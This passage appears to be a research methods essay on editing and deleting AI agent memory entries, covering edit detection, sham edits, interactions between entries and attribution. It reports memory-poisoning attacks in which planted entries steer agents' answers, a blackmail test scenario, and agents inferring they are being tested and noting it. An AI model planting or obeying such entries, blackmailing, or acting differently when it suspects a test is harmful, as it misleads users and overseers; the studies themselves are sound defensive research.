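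Models rarely disowned their own text on these questions. Opus 4.5 never did, and the highest rate was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash in the thinking condition. On transcripts of coding tasks, however, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Some other models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded, whoever had written it. If an agent says its notes are not its own, that is therefore weak evidence that it has noticed an edit, unless researchers know how often it disowns unedited notes.

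Models also seldom comment on edits unless asked. The researchers replaced single turns in 198 conversations, so that every model saw the same material. Opus 4.6 was best at telling original from replaced turns. It rated a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. But when the researchers simply asked models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented on the replacement.

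### Separate reactions to style and content

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of position, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. They report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Opus 4.5, foreign wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while an opposing position multiplied them by 1.7. An opposing position multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while foreign wording had no clear effect on resistance in the analysis the researchers consider more reliable.

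Two smaller Claude models followed the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash did not. Foreign wording didn't change how often it detected edits, while an opposing position multiplied the odds of detection by 3.7. Researchers therefore can't assume that every model detects edits by their wording. For the Claude models, matching the agent's style should make an edit less noticeable, but it wouldn't stop the agent from returning to the view it would otherwise have held.

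Some cues come from the testing software. The researchers used Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, to save and reload conversations. Inspect attached hidden tags containing an encoded message number to GPT-5.2's messages. The tags didn't appear in the program's transcript viewer, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as a reason to think it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags shifted its answers about authorship by 24 percentage points on ordinary chats. On coding transcripts, the answers shifted by 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that is a difference of only four transcripts out of 47.

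Memory software could leave similar marks, such as an edit date or a new identification number, on every entry that researchers change. To find these marks, researchers have to read the exact text that reaches the model, since their own screen may not show all of it.

An agent can also discover the experiment from the files around its memory store. In early Eko runs, some agents inferred from the surrounding directories that they were subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what the researchers might be testing. Such notes would then influence later sessions in any arm where they occurred. Cloos and colleagues solved this by running each agent in a sandbox with its own limited view of the file system. Without a sandbox, an agent might find a folder named after its experimental arm, or an earlier version of the file that someone has just edited.

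### From inserted replies to memory files

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted text into the model's own turns in a conversation. Applying their results to memory files is an inference, and there are reasons for and against it.

The main reason to think a model might notice edits to its notes is that models react to their own writing even outside their own turns. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all of its probability on one next word and high when it spreads it over many. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. For Llama-3.1-70B, this was true whether the text appeared as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn or with no conversation format, although the gap was largest in the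 assistant's turn. A model might therefore react in the same way, but more weakly, to a note it reads in a file.

If so, an edit worded unlike the agent's own writing could make the agent's behaviour less predictable even if it never identifies the edit. Measuring the effect of a deletion might then take more runs. G. and Lindsey didn't test this. They used simple prompts and older models, and they point out that agents mix their own writing with large amounts of other text, such as documents and tool results.

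An edit to a memory file may not look wrong to the model, because agents expect to find other people's writing in files. A sentence in an unfamiliar style is strange in the model's own reply, but not in a file that colleagues also edit. This difference between replies and files may be smaller for an agent like Eko, whose instructions describe its files as its own memory.

Current agents may be better at recognising edits than these figures suggest. G. and Lindsey found no difference between a model's own text and other text in models with about two billion parameters, and the largest difference in those with about 70 billion. Several of the older or smaller models that Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested almost never detected inserted text, and all the models they tested predate those that now run the most capable agents.

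### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled text

Macar and colleagues, whose resilience measure counts how often a deleted idea returns, also compared ways of adding an idea. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They used the earlier scenario, in which an assistant may blackmail an executive, and a second in which it may expose private information as a whistleblower. They edited the model's reasoning by inserting sentences that might discourage these actions, for instance by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or mentioning another option.

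The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a continuation that expressed the intended idea. They examined the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored it, acknowledged it, or changed its plan.

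| Inserted sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled on the spot | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Same model, different run | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| From another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
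| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11% of the resampled ones. The shares that changed the plan were much closer, at 62% to 65% for off-policy sentences and 67% for resampled ones. Final decisions differed far more. Off-policy sentences mostly left the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing about the same, while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced it by up to 100%. Evidently, the off-policy sentences often changed the next few words and then lost their influence. Macar and colleagues say these sentences read as out of place, so the model ignored or quickly overwrote them.

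A researcher who had used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that doubts and ethical concerns hardly affect these decisions. A handwritten memory entry could mislead in the same way. Using the agent's own writing isn't enough to prevent this, because sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones. The result seems to depend on whether the text fits the place where it appears.

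Some of the advantage of the model's own sentences could come from their content, though. The researchers matched the sentences for general meaning, but one that the model wrote for that exact point may be more specific to the situation, and so more persuasive. The researchers also edited reasoning that was still under way, and a model may treat a finished note differently.

An agent doesn't always react to an odd-looking edit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons in ReasoningBank with strings of symbols, the agents' success hardly changed. Researchers therefore have to measure the reaction in their own set-up rather than assume its size.

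### Notes that contradict what the model already knows

An edit can be fully consistent with the rest of the memory store and still contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attackers who store misleading facts or false study notes before the agent answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers could use the same setup to measure how well a model must have learned an answer in training to give it even when its notes contradict it.

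The study of prefilling provides the nearest evidence, although it concerns preferences instead of facts. The researchers grouped questions by how consistently Opus 4.5 had answered them in seven runs, then inserted the opposite answer. The model resisted more often when its answers had been more consistent, but it detected the insertions at about the same rate. The researchers also tried 331 questions about ethics and about goals such as gaining power, on which training gives models firm views. Resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while detection accuracy, averaged over altered and unaltered text, fell from 67% to 53%, where 50% is chance. The model disowned the inserted text in almost none of its replies. Instead, it treated the question as a leading one or the text as its own error.

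If models treat facts in the same way, they will often disregard a note that contradicts something they know well, and they won't report anything suspicious. Editing a note to create such a contradiction would then give a null result, even for an agent that follows all its other notes.

Two Eko agents show that a model doesn't always prefer its own expectations to its notes. Agent 7 followed its false note about stacking blocks, although the same model built taller towers without it. Another agent recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but later tried again from a higher position, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the Spire. Both agents had written these notes themselves, so the rest of their memory probably supported the notes. An agent may be quicker to reject a false note that researchers insert, because that note may lack such support.

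Researchers can avoid this problem by editing an arbitrary detail, such as the client's choice of weekday. If they have to edit a fact that the model might get right without its memory, they can test this by asking about the fact many times with no memory provided. They can then report the effect of the edit separately for facts that the model consistently gets right and facts that it doesn't.

### Sham edits and edits in the agent's own words

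A sham edit should have the same visible flaws as the real edit, so that both disturb the store equally. If deleting the target leaves a gap in a numbered list, the sham deletion should leave one too. If researchers rewrite the target, the sham should reword it with the meaning intact, using the same writer or model. They then compare the two edited stores with each other:

Ȳ(S with sham edit) − Ȳ(S with real edit).

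In the earlier example of routine releases, a sham deletion that left a similar gap would also lower the rate from 80% to 50%. The difference between the real and sham deletions would be zero, which is correct.

A sham edit would capture much of an agent's reaction to foreign wording, but little of its reaction to content it disagrees with. The evidence comes from the study of prefilling, where some of the inserted text supported the answer the model already preferred, so it resembled a sham edit. The odds that Opus 4.5 detected this text were not much lower than for opposing text, but the odds that it resisted were 32 times lower.

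Researchers can also try to make the edit less noticeable by having the agent's own model write it, but simply asking for the text may not be enough. In the standard version of the prefilling tests, Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted text itself but still disowned 34% of the thinking insertions and 35% of the direct answers. When the researchers gave it five of its own ordinary replies to imitate, these rates fell to 6% and zero, and the past-round rate fell from 9% to zero. Resistance also fell, but by less.

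To resample a memory entry, an experimenter would return the agent to the moment when it wrote the original note and have it rewrite the note until a version has the required content. This is slow if the content is unlikely, and may never work if the content contradicts what the agent has just seen. Having a different model rewrite the entries is easier. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a system that protects agents from harmful memories, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites risky entries before the agent acts. But if the agent runs on another model, the rewritten entries may differ in style from its other notes.

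### Repairing references and rebuilding the store

Wording an edit carefully doesn't help if the rest of the memory store still refers to the old entry. Researchers have to correct at least the index lines, numbering, links, dates and any summary that repeats the original. When they change a fact, they also have to change entries that mention its consequences, such as a note that the agent moved a Friday release to Monday because of that fact.

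A more thorough method is to alter the agent's history and let it write its own notes. The researchers would replay the period in which the agent learned about the backup, with the job running on Tuesdays throughout, and use the resulting memory store. Its entries should then agree with one another and be in the agent's own style. Like the never-exposed control, this method requires several replays, because agents that start out the same can record different things. The 13 Eko agents started from identical files and an identical island, yet only about half of them recorded the mid-jump throw. Comparing one original store with one rebuilt store would mix this variation with the effect of the altered fact. Each Eko history also takes 30 hours to produce.

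### Asking the agent whether it noticed

Researchers who want to ask the agent whether anything in its memory looked wrong should do so only after recording the outcome, because the question can change the agent's behaviour. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. In the past-round condition, the warning also raised the share of untampered cases that counted as resistance from 1% to 12%. An agent given the same warning might distrust its genuine notes.

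Detection also depends on how the researchers ask the question. In the past-round condition, accuracy was near chance when they asked for an immediate answer. It rose to about 70% when they let the model reason first or described the signs of tampering. Accuracy was lower in every condition when they asked only whether the model had written every word itself, without mentioning tampering.

A model that correctly reports an edit may not have noticed it while working. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Once the answer was complete, they replaced the model's internal record of the question with one that matched the inserted text. The model then almost always stopped reporting the insertion, although the answer was unchanged. Apparently, it had compared the question with the answer only when it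 made its report.

Researchers should therefore ask agents with intact, sham-edited and edited stores the same question. If all three groups report tampering equally often, the reports don't show that the agents noticed the real edit. Researchers should also keep the replies out of the memory store, or the question will influence later sessions.

Discarding every run in which an agent reports tampering would not solve the problem. Such agents may be more careful in other ways, so the remaining runs would no longer be comparable with the intact arm. Agents that resisted the edit without detecting it would also remain in the data.

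### Why a consistent edit may no longer isolate one entry

Each repair makes the edit more believable but changes more of the store. A rebuilt store may differ from the original in almost every line. If the agent's behaviour changes, the researchers know that the different history changed it, but not which entry was responsible.

This is no problem if they want to know whether the agent relies on a fact, since a fact can affect many entries. It is a problem if they want to know whether one particular note matters. In that case, they can make the repairs in both arms. Let S₀ be the store after they have removed the index line, links and numbering that refer to the target entry e, but with e itself still in place. The total change then splits into two parts:

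Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S₀ without e) = [Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S₀)] + [Ȳ(S₀) − Ȳ(S₀ without e)].

The first part is the effect of the repairs, and the second is the effect of the entry. If the Friday agent postpones 90% of deployments with the original store, 85% with the repaired store and 30% after the note is also deleted, the repairs account for 5 percentage points and the note for 55.

The repairs must not prevent the agent from finding the note. In Claude Code, the model opens topic files only when it needs them, so removing the index line could hide the note in both arms. Replacing that line with a neutral one, such as "deployment notes", avoids this if the file also contains other material.

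Making the repairs in both arms works for text that only points to the entry, but not for text that is evidence of the same fact, such as the log line about the failed Friday release. Removing that line from both arms would take away information that the intact agent may be using, and leaving it in would let the agent in the deletion arm recover the fact or notice a contradiction. For such entries, researchers have to choose between a consistent store and one that differs from the original by a single note.

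## Entries that mask, need or displace one another

Even when researchers delete an entry without the agent detecting it, the result depends on what else is in the agent's memory. Another entry may produce the same behaviour by itself, or the deleted entry may have worked only together with another. The deletion may also let a new entry into the context, where it too influences the agent's behaviour.

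### Two notes, four averages

Suppose the Friday agent has the note about the backup job and also a rule against making changes before a weekend. It postpones 20% of Friday deployments if it has neither entry, and 90% if it has one or both. Deleting just one of the entries leaves the rate at 90%, because the other is enough to keep it there.

The agent could instead have two different notes, one saying that deployments fail during a full backup and the other that the full backup runs on Fridays. It postpones 90% of Friday deployments if it has both, but only 20% if it has one or neither. Deleting either note lowers the rate by 70 percentage points.

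*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives short examples of both situations. In one, the context contains a sentence giving the release date of a television series and a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either text leaves the model's answer almost as likely as before. In the other, a model has to work out whether Alice is taller than Charlie from one text stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text supports the answer alone, so both could appear useless in a test that supplied them one at a time.

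Let A and B be the two entries. Write Ȳ(AB), Ȳ(A), Ȳ(B) and Ȳ(∅) for the average score when the store contains both, only A, only B or neither, with everything else in the store unchanged. Then

leave-one-out effect of A = Ȳ(AB) − Ȳ(B)

Shapley value of A = ½[Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(∅)] + ½[Ȳ(AB) − Ȳ(B)]

interaction term = Ȳ(AB) − Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B) + Ȳ(∅).

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. It is the average amount an entry contributes across all possible orders of adding the entries. With two entries, A and B, there are two orders, and A comes first in one and second in the other. The interaction term is the joint effect of the entries minus the effect each has alone.

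When either entry suffices, the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. A adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The interaction term is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. When the agent needs both entries, the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A adds nothing if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.35. The interaction term is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.7.

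The table also includes a pair whose effects simply add up.

| | Either entry suffices | The agent needs both | The effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither entry | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One entry | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Both entries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction term | −0.70 | +0.70 | 0 |

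In all three columns, the two entries together raise the rate by 0.7. The leave-one-out effects add up to zero in the first column and to 1.4 in the second. Each 0.7 in the second column correctly shows that the entry was necessary, but the two figures can't be shares of a total because both include the same joint effect. Shapley values can be shares because they always add up to the total, but they are identical in all three columns. Of the three quantities, only the interaction term shows how the entries depend on each other, both when they are in the store and when they are out of it.

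An entry that needs another entry to have an effect can also look weak. If the note about the Friday schedule reaches the context in only a tenth of runs, deleting the note about backups lowers the postponement rate by about 7 points instead of 70.

The same quantities exist for larger groups. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, writes the average score with a set S of entries as a sum of interaction terms, one for every group G inside S:

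Ȳ(S) = Σ θ(G), over all groups G within S.

The term for the empty group is the baseline score, and the term for a single entry is what it adds to an empty set. The Shapley value of an entry is then

φ(e) = Σ θ(G) / |G|, over all groups G that contain e,

where |G| is the number of entries in the group. Each joint effect is divided equally among the entries that produce it. When either of two entries suffices, each has a term of 0.7 by itself and the pair has a term of −0.7, which gives 0.7 − 0.7/2 = 0.35 as before.

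A negative interaction term doesn't prove that two entries contain the same information. Suppose A and B give the agent unrelated reasons to postpone a deployment, and each leads it to wait in half of the runs in which it would otherwise have gone ahead. If the agent postpones at a rate of 0.2 with neither entry, the rate is 0.6 with either one and 0.8 with both, so the interaction term is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.2. The second entry adds less only because the agent already postpones most deployments with the first. Deleting an entry similarly has less effect when the agent re-derives its content.

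### One piece of text that cancels another

The interaction term is also negative when one piece of text cancels the effect of another. Nakayashiki (2026) measured a case of this in a series of preregistered studies, reported in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*. In each run, a model received six one-line memories from earlier sessions and could look up the original record behind one of them before acting. The store could also include a field specifying which memory to check first.

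The field came in several versions. One gave a target memory's identifier. Another gave a criterion that picked out the same memory, namely a record that might rule out a course of action the model wasn't currently planning. A third gave the criterion followed by the identifier in brackets. The table shows how often two Claude models chose to check the target.

| Model | No field | Identifier | Criterion | Both | Interaction term |
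|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 | −0.975 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | +0.45 |

For Opus 5, the interaction term is 0.05 − 0.025 − 1 + 0 = −0.975. A researcher who deleted the criterion from the version with both parts would see checks of the target fall from two in 40 to one in 40, and would probably conclude that the model ignored the criterion. But with the criterion alone, every check went to the target, so deleting the identifier instead would raise the number from two to 40. An Eko agent likewise improved at one task after the researchers erased a technique from its notes.

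The interaction term has the same sign here as when either entry suffices, but here the two parts together achieve almost nothing. Researchers therefore need to report all four averages along with it.

To find out what caused the cancellation, Nakayashiki replaced the identifier with other short additions. With the words "as stated" in brackets, Opus 5 still checked the target in all 40 runs, so the extra length alone can't explain its behaviour. With the identifier of a different memory, it never checked either the target or the other memory. Another Claude model, Fable 5, checked the target in only three runs with "as stated", down from 40. When Nakayashiki added a line telling Opus 5 that the operator had set the field and that the model should follow the field, its checks rose from one run in 25 to all 25. Nakayashiki draws no conclusion about the mechanism, because that line adds authority,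 an instruction and emphasis at once.

The size of the cancellation depended on the scenario. When Nakayashiki repeated the test in a second hand-written scenario, about procurement, adding the identifier again cut Opus 5's checks of the target, from 25 of 25 to one of 25. Across 72 scenarios written by other models, the fall was smaller, from 286 of 288 to 167 of 288. For Haiku 4.5, adding the identifier in the same 72 scenarios raised the rate by 75 percentage points. Adding the same text can thus have opposite effects on two models from the same company, so an interaction measured on one model does not reliably predict the interaction in another. The pieces of text in these tests were parts of a single field. Two separate entries might interact less, especially if the agent reads them at different times.

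### Harmful entries that hide one another

Masking matters when developers search a store for entries that mislead the agent. If two entries contain the same false claim, deleting only one leaves the agent as wrong as before.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem showing that leave-one-out deletion can miss the harm done by interchangeable entries. Suppose that the agent's expected score falls by Δ whether its context contains entry i, entry j or both. When both are present, deleting either one leaves the other, so the score doesn't change and each entry has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The Shapley value instead averages an entry's effect over all the orders in which the entries could be added. Entry i lowers the score by Δ in the half of the orders where it comes before j, and has no effect in the other half because j has already lowered the score. Its Shapley value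 is therefore −Δ/2, as is j's. With r interchangeable entries, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of −Δ/r.

The paper concludes only that a zero leave-one-out effect doesn't rule out a harmful contribution. A zero effect isn't evidence of harm, and many entries with no effect are simply irrelevant.

*MeClear* hides harmful entries while the agent answers one question. Yang and colleagues tested it on 745 cases built from long conversations. In one case, the question was how some dogs reacted to snow. The correct answer was that they were confused, but the researchers planted two paraphrases of the claim that they were excited. Either paraphrase alone lowered the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out deletion identified neither. *MeClear* estimated their Shapley values at −0.281 and −0.156 and hid both, and the agent then answered correctly.

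Leave-one-out deletion restored the correct answer in 6.3% of the 285 cases with two interchangeable false entries, while *MeClear* restored it in 68.4%. The methods were nearly equal on the 375 cases with one false entry, at 87.2% and 89.6%. In another 85 cases, two entries did damage jointly. *MeClear* restored the answer in 91.8% of these, and the study's overall figures imply that leave-one-out deletion did about as well, which makes sense because removing one entry is enough if the damage requires both. The researchers constructed and selected the cases for these structures, so the results don't show how often real stores contain interchangeable errors.

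Shapley values can also miss harmful entries if enough of them repeat the same claim, because the harm is divided among the copies. *MeClear* treats an entry as harmful only if its estimated value is below −0.05. Four copies of a claim that lowers the score by 0.2 would each have a value of −0.05, so none would be treated as harmful even if the estimates were perfect.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful action that an agent has already taken and try to find the entries responsible. They score each retrieved entry by replaying the event without it:

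influence(e) = harm in the original event − harm in the replay without e.

Harm is 1 if the agent did what an attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. In one test, an attacker used ordinary conversations to plant entries telling the agent to change the letter of its multiple-choice answer whenever a question mentioned food. The attack worked on 70% of test questions with GPT-4o. Removing the entries with the highest replay scores reduced this to 32%. When Tan and colleagues combined the replay score with a search for entries that contradicted similar ones, the attack stopped working altogether.

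How well the cleanup worked depended on the share of planted entries in the store. No attacks succeeded after the cleanup when planted entries made up 20% of the store, but 60% succeeded when the share was 25%, and 90% when it was 50%. Tan and colleagues suggest that removing one planted entry achieves little when others support the same behaviour. The search for contradictions also becomes less effective because the planted entries agree with one another, so this masking is probably only part of the explanation.

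### Causes that fail the "but for" test

Leave-one-out deletion applies a test from law. Courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, and researchers ask whether the behaviour would have happened without the entry. The test gives a strange answer when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. Either fire alone would have burned the house down, so the test seems to imply that neither destroyed it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

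The legal scholar Richard Wright named a better criterion for such cases the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, and if the rest of that set would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire counts as a cause because it was enough to destroy the house when combined with ordinary conditions such as dry timber, and those conditions alone would not have destroyed it.

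The Friday note also passes this test when the agent has the weekend rule. The note, the request and the model's general caution were together enough to make the agent wait, and the request and the caution alone were not. The note fails the "but for" test only because the rule formed a second sufficient set. These sets resemble the groups of clues that imply a fact, except that they are sufficient for an action.

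Requiring each condition to be necessary to a sufficient set excludes irrelevant ones. A note about expense claims could be added to a set that is already sufficient, but the set would be sufficient without it. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to teams of agents. They trace which agents supplied the information behind a result, list the groups that were enough to support it, and discard any group that contains a smaller sufficient one. In their example, agent B supplies the key evidence, agent E writes the answer from it, and agent C rewrites the evidence for another purpose. B and E are sufficient together, so the group of B, C and E is discarded and C gets no credit.

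Jiang and colleagues then turn the remaining groups into a formula, with A and B each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. "A or B" becomes A + B − AB, and "A and B" becomes AB. The coefficient of AB is therefore −1 for "or" and +1 for "and". The notes raise the postponement rate by 0.7, so multiplying each coefficient by 0.7 gives the interaction terms of −0.7 and +0.7.

If a language-model agent postpones 90% of deployments with a note and 20% without it, no set of entries is strictly sufficient, so researchers have to choose a working definition, such as a set that raises the rate to at least 85%. The order in which the agent reads entries can matter too. Suppose the agent sees the weekend rule in its index, decides to wait, and never opens the file containing the backup note. If researchers delete the rule, the agent opens the file and still waits. The four averages are the same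 as when the agent reads both entries and either is enough, but here the note played no part in the original decision. Researchers can distinguish the two situations only by checking the record of which files the agent opened.

### When a deletion lets another entry in

Unlike the cases so far, displacement involves an entry that wasn't in the agent's context before the deletion. Many memory systems retrieve a fixed number of entries, usually written k. If researchers delete one of these k entries from the store, the system instead retrieves the entry that previously ranked just below the cutoff.

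Let R be the other k − 1 retrieved entries, e the deleted entry and n the newcomer. The experiment measures

Ȳ(R with e) − Ȳ(R with n) = [Ȳ(R with e) − Ȳ(R)] − [Ȳ(R with n) − Ȳ(R)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the deleted entry in the context, and the second is the effect of the entry that replaces it. The deletion effect is the difference between them, so it is zero whenever they are equal, even if both are large.

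Suppose the Friday agent retrieves the note, a deployment checklist and a list of contacts. With only the checklist and the contacts, it postpones 30% of Friday deployments. Adding the note raises this by 60 percentage points, to 90%. If the note is deleted, the agent retrieves the fourth-ranked entry in its place, so the measured effect of the deletion depends on what that entry is.

| Entry that takes the note's place | Postponement rate after deletion | Measured effect |
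|---|---|---|
| A warning that releases before public holidays often go badly | 85% | 5 points |
| A note about expense claims | 30% | 60 points |
| A log of a Friday release that went smoothly | 10% | 80 points |

The first row reproduces the five-point effect from the original Friday example. The warning doesn't mention the backup or Fridays, so a search for leftover copies of the note would miss it. The never-exposed control wouldn't reveal the problem either, because an agent that never had the note would probably retrieve the warning too.

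Displacement can happen without a search system. Claude Code loads only the top of its index, so deleting a line from a long index can move a line from below the cutoff into the part that loads.

Researchers can detect displacement by comparing the lists of retrieved entries in the two arms. They can prevent it by recording the context from the intact arm and removing the target from that text, without running retrieval again. *MeClear* does this for every combination of entries it tests. *MemAudit* can do the same in its question-answering test, where the software records which entries it retrieved. Its other test, in which an agent shops online, has no such record, so the software repeats retrieval after each removal. In a store full of planted entries, another planted entry could then replace the one removed, and the removed entry would get a replay score of zero even though it was harmful.

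Whether to prevent displacement depends on the question. A developer who wants to predict the effect of a permanent deletion should allow the replacement entry, because it will also be retrieved in normal use, but a researcher who wants to know whether the agent was using the deleted entry should block the replacement. Running both versions separates the effects of the two entries. In the first row of the table, the version with a fixed context would give 60 points and the version with new retrieval would give 5, so the replacement accounts for the 55-point difference.

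### What a fixed number of retrieved entries conceals

Estimating the value of entries from ordinary logs runs into the same difficulty. Behnam considers a log that records, for each task, which entries the agent retrieved and how well it did. If the agent always retrieves exactly k entries, the log doesn't determine the value of any entry, however many tasks it covers.

Suppose first that the expected score is a baseline b plus a contribution v for each retrieved entry. Adding any number c to every entry's contribution and subtracting kc from the baseline leaves the predicted score for every task unchanged, because each task involves k entries. The log is therefore compatible with any value for a given entry.

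The estimate has the same problem when entries interact. If researchers make the same change to the baseline and the single-entry terms but leave all the interaction terms for pairs and larger groups as they are, every Shapley value again moves by c.

In the following example, an agent has four entries and always retrieves two. All three accounts predict the same score for every pair.

| Account | Baseline | A | B | C | D | Score with A and B | Score with C and D | Score with A alone |
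|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Entry D is useless in the first account, helpful in the second and harmful in the third. Runs with A alone would show which account is right, because the accounts predict different scores for them. Further pairs would not show this, however many were run.

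The log in this example determines the differences between entries, such as the 0.1 by which A exceeds B. Those differences are enough for a developer who will always retrieve two entries and wants to pick the best two, but they do not show whether an entry helps at all. A deletion experiment has the same limitation if the system refills the vacant place. Both arms then contain k entries, so the experiment measures the difference between the deleted entry and its replacement, but not how much either one helps.

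Removing the ambiguity requires varying the number of entries retrieved. Two retrieval sizes can be enough if the entries' contributions add up. If pairs of entries also interact, determining every term requires at least three sizes, and each further level of interaction requires at least one more.

Varying the number of entries retrieved isn't always enough. Suppose a system ranks the entries for each question and takes the top three, five or eight. The top three always appear for that question, so their joint effect is hard to separate from the baseline. The fourth and fifth always appear together, as do the sixth to eighth. If two entries appear in exactly the same tasks throughout the log, researchers can raise the value of one and lower the value of the other by the same amount without changing any prediction, so the log can determine at most their combined value. In the Friday store,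 the note about backups and the note about their schedule might always be retrieved together, in which case any separate scores for them would be arbitrary.

Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found that their logs didn't determine the value of any entry. Most of these benchmarks fix the number of retrieved entries and give each question or document its own store. When a question has ten entries of its own and is asked only once, the result can determine the value of at most one of them.

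Behnam proposes a method called LEDGER, which reports an entry's value only if the log determines it and treats entries with identical retrieval histories as one. In future retrievals, it also varies the number of entries and reserves about 40% of the places for relevant entries that the system has seldom retrieved. Behnam tested this on a shared store of 2,971 passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Retrieving the top three, five or eight passages determined the value of 0.1% of the passages in the store. LEDGER determined the value of 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on a separate set of questions. On the long conversations in LoCoMo, its retrieval rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

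A value that the log determines is not necessarily a causal effect. These calculations assume that the entries' contributions add up. LEDGER also chooses entries partly by their relevance to the question, so its values can carry the same bias as other comparisons based on logs. Behnam acknowledges that they describe an association. Experimenters can avoid this bias by deciding at random which entries to include, independently of the task. Random inclusion also varies the number of entries and separates those that normally appear together. It would make a deployed agent worse at its job, so it is better suited to a test agent with no users.

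### Testing several entries together

The most direct control for masking is joint deletion, in which researchers delete both entries that they suspect can replace each other. In the example, deleting the backup note and the weekend rule together lowers the postponement rate from 90% to 20%. The rate would also fall to 20% if the agent needed both entries, so researchers also have to delete each entry alone to distinguish the two cases. A single deletion leaves the rate at 90% if either entry is enough, as in the example, and lowers it to 20% if the agent needs both.

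Researchers can also start from an empty store and add one entry at a time. This shows the full effect of an entry that is sufficient by itself, because no other entry can mask it, but shows no effect for an entry that needs a partner. An empty store is also unusual for an experienced agent, and the first entry may have an effect just by being there. Researchers can reduce this problem by starting with irrelevant filler entries and replacing them one by one with the real ones.

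A factorial design tests every combination of present and absent entries. Two entries give four combinations, five give 2⁵ = 32 and ten give 1,024. With five entries, researchers can calculate every leave-one-out effect, Shapley value and interaction term from the average result for each of the 32 combinations.

The design uses its runs efficiently. With 20 runs for each of the 32 combinations, there are 640 runs, and each entry is present in half of them. For an outcome near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between runs with and without an entry is about 8 points. Dividing the 640 runs among an intact arm and five single-deletion arms would leave about 107 runs per arm and raise the margin to about 13 points. Interactions are harder to measure, with a margin of about 15 points for a pair of entries, averaged over the other three.

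The difference between the two halves is an average over all combinations of the other entries, so it can hide masking too. Suppose any one of five entries is enough to raise the postponement rate from 20% to 90%. Each entry then matters only when the other four are absent, which is one of their 16 combinations. Its average effect is 0.7/16, or about 4 percentage points, while its Shapley value is 0.7/5, or 14 points. Comparing the average rates for each combination reveals the masking, because the rate is low only when all five entries are absent.

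If 32 combinations are too many to run, researchers can run a suitable half, such as the 16 with one, three or five entries present. These are enough to estimate the baseline, the five single-entry terms and the ten pairwise interactions, provided that no group of three or more entries has a joint effect of its own. The five interchangeable entries violate this condition, so the estimates for them would be wrong. An extra run with all five absent would at least reveal the error.

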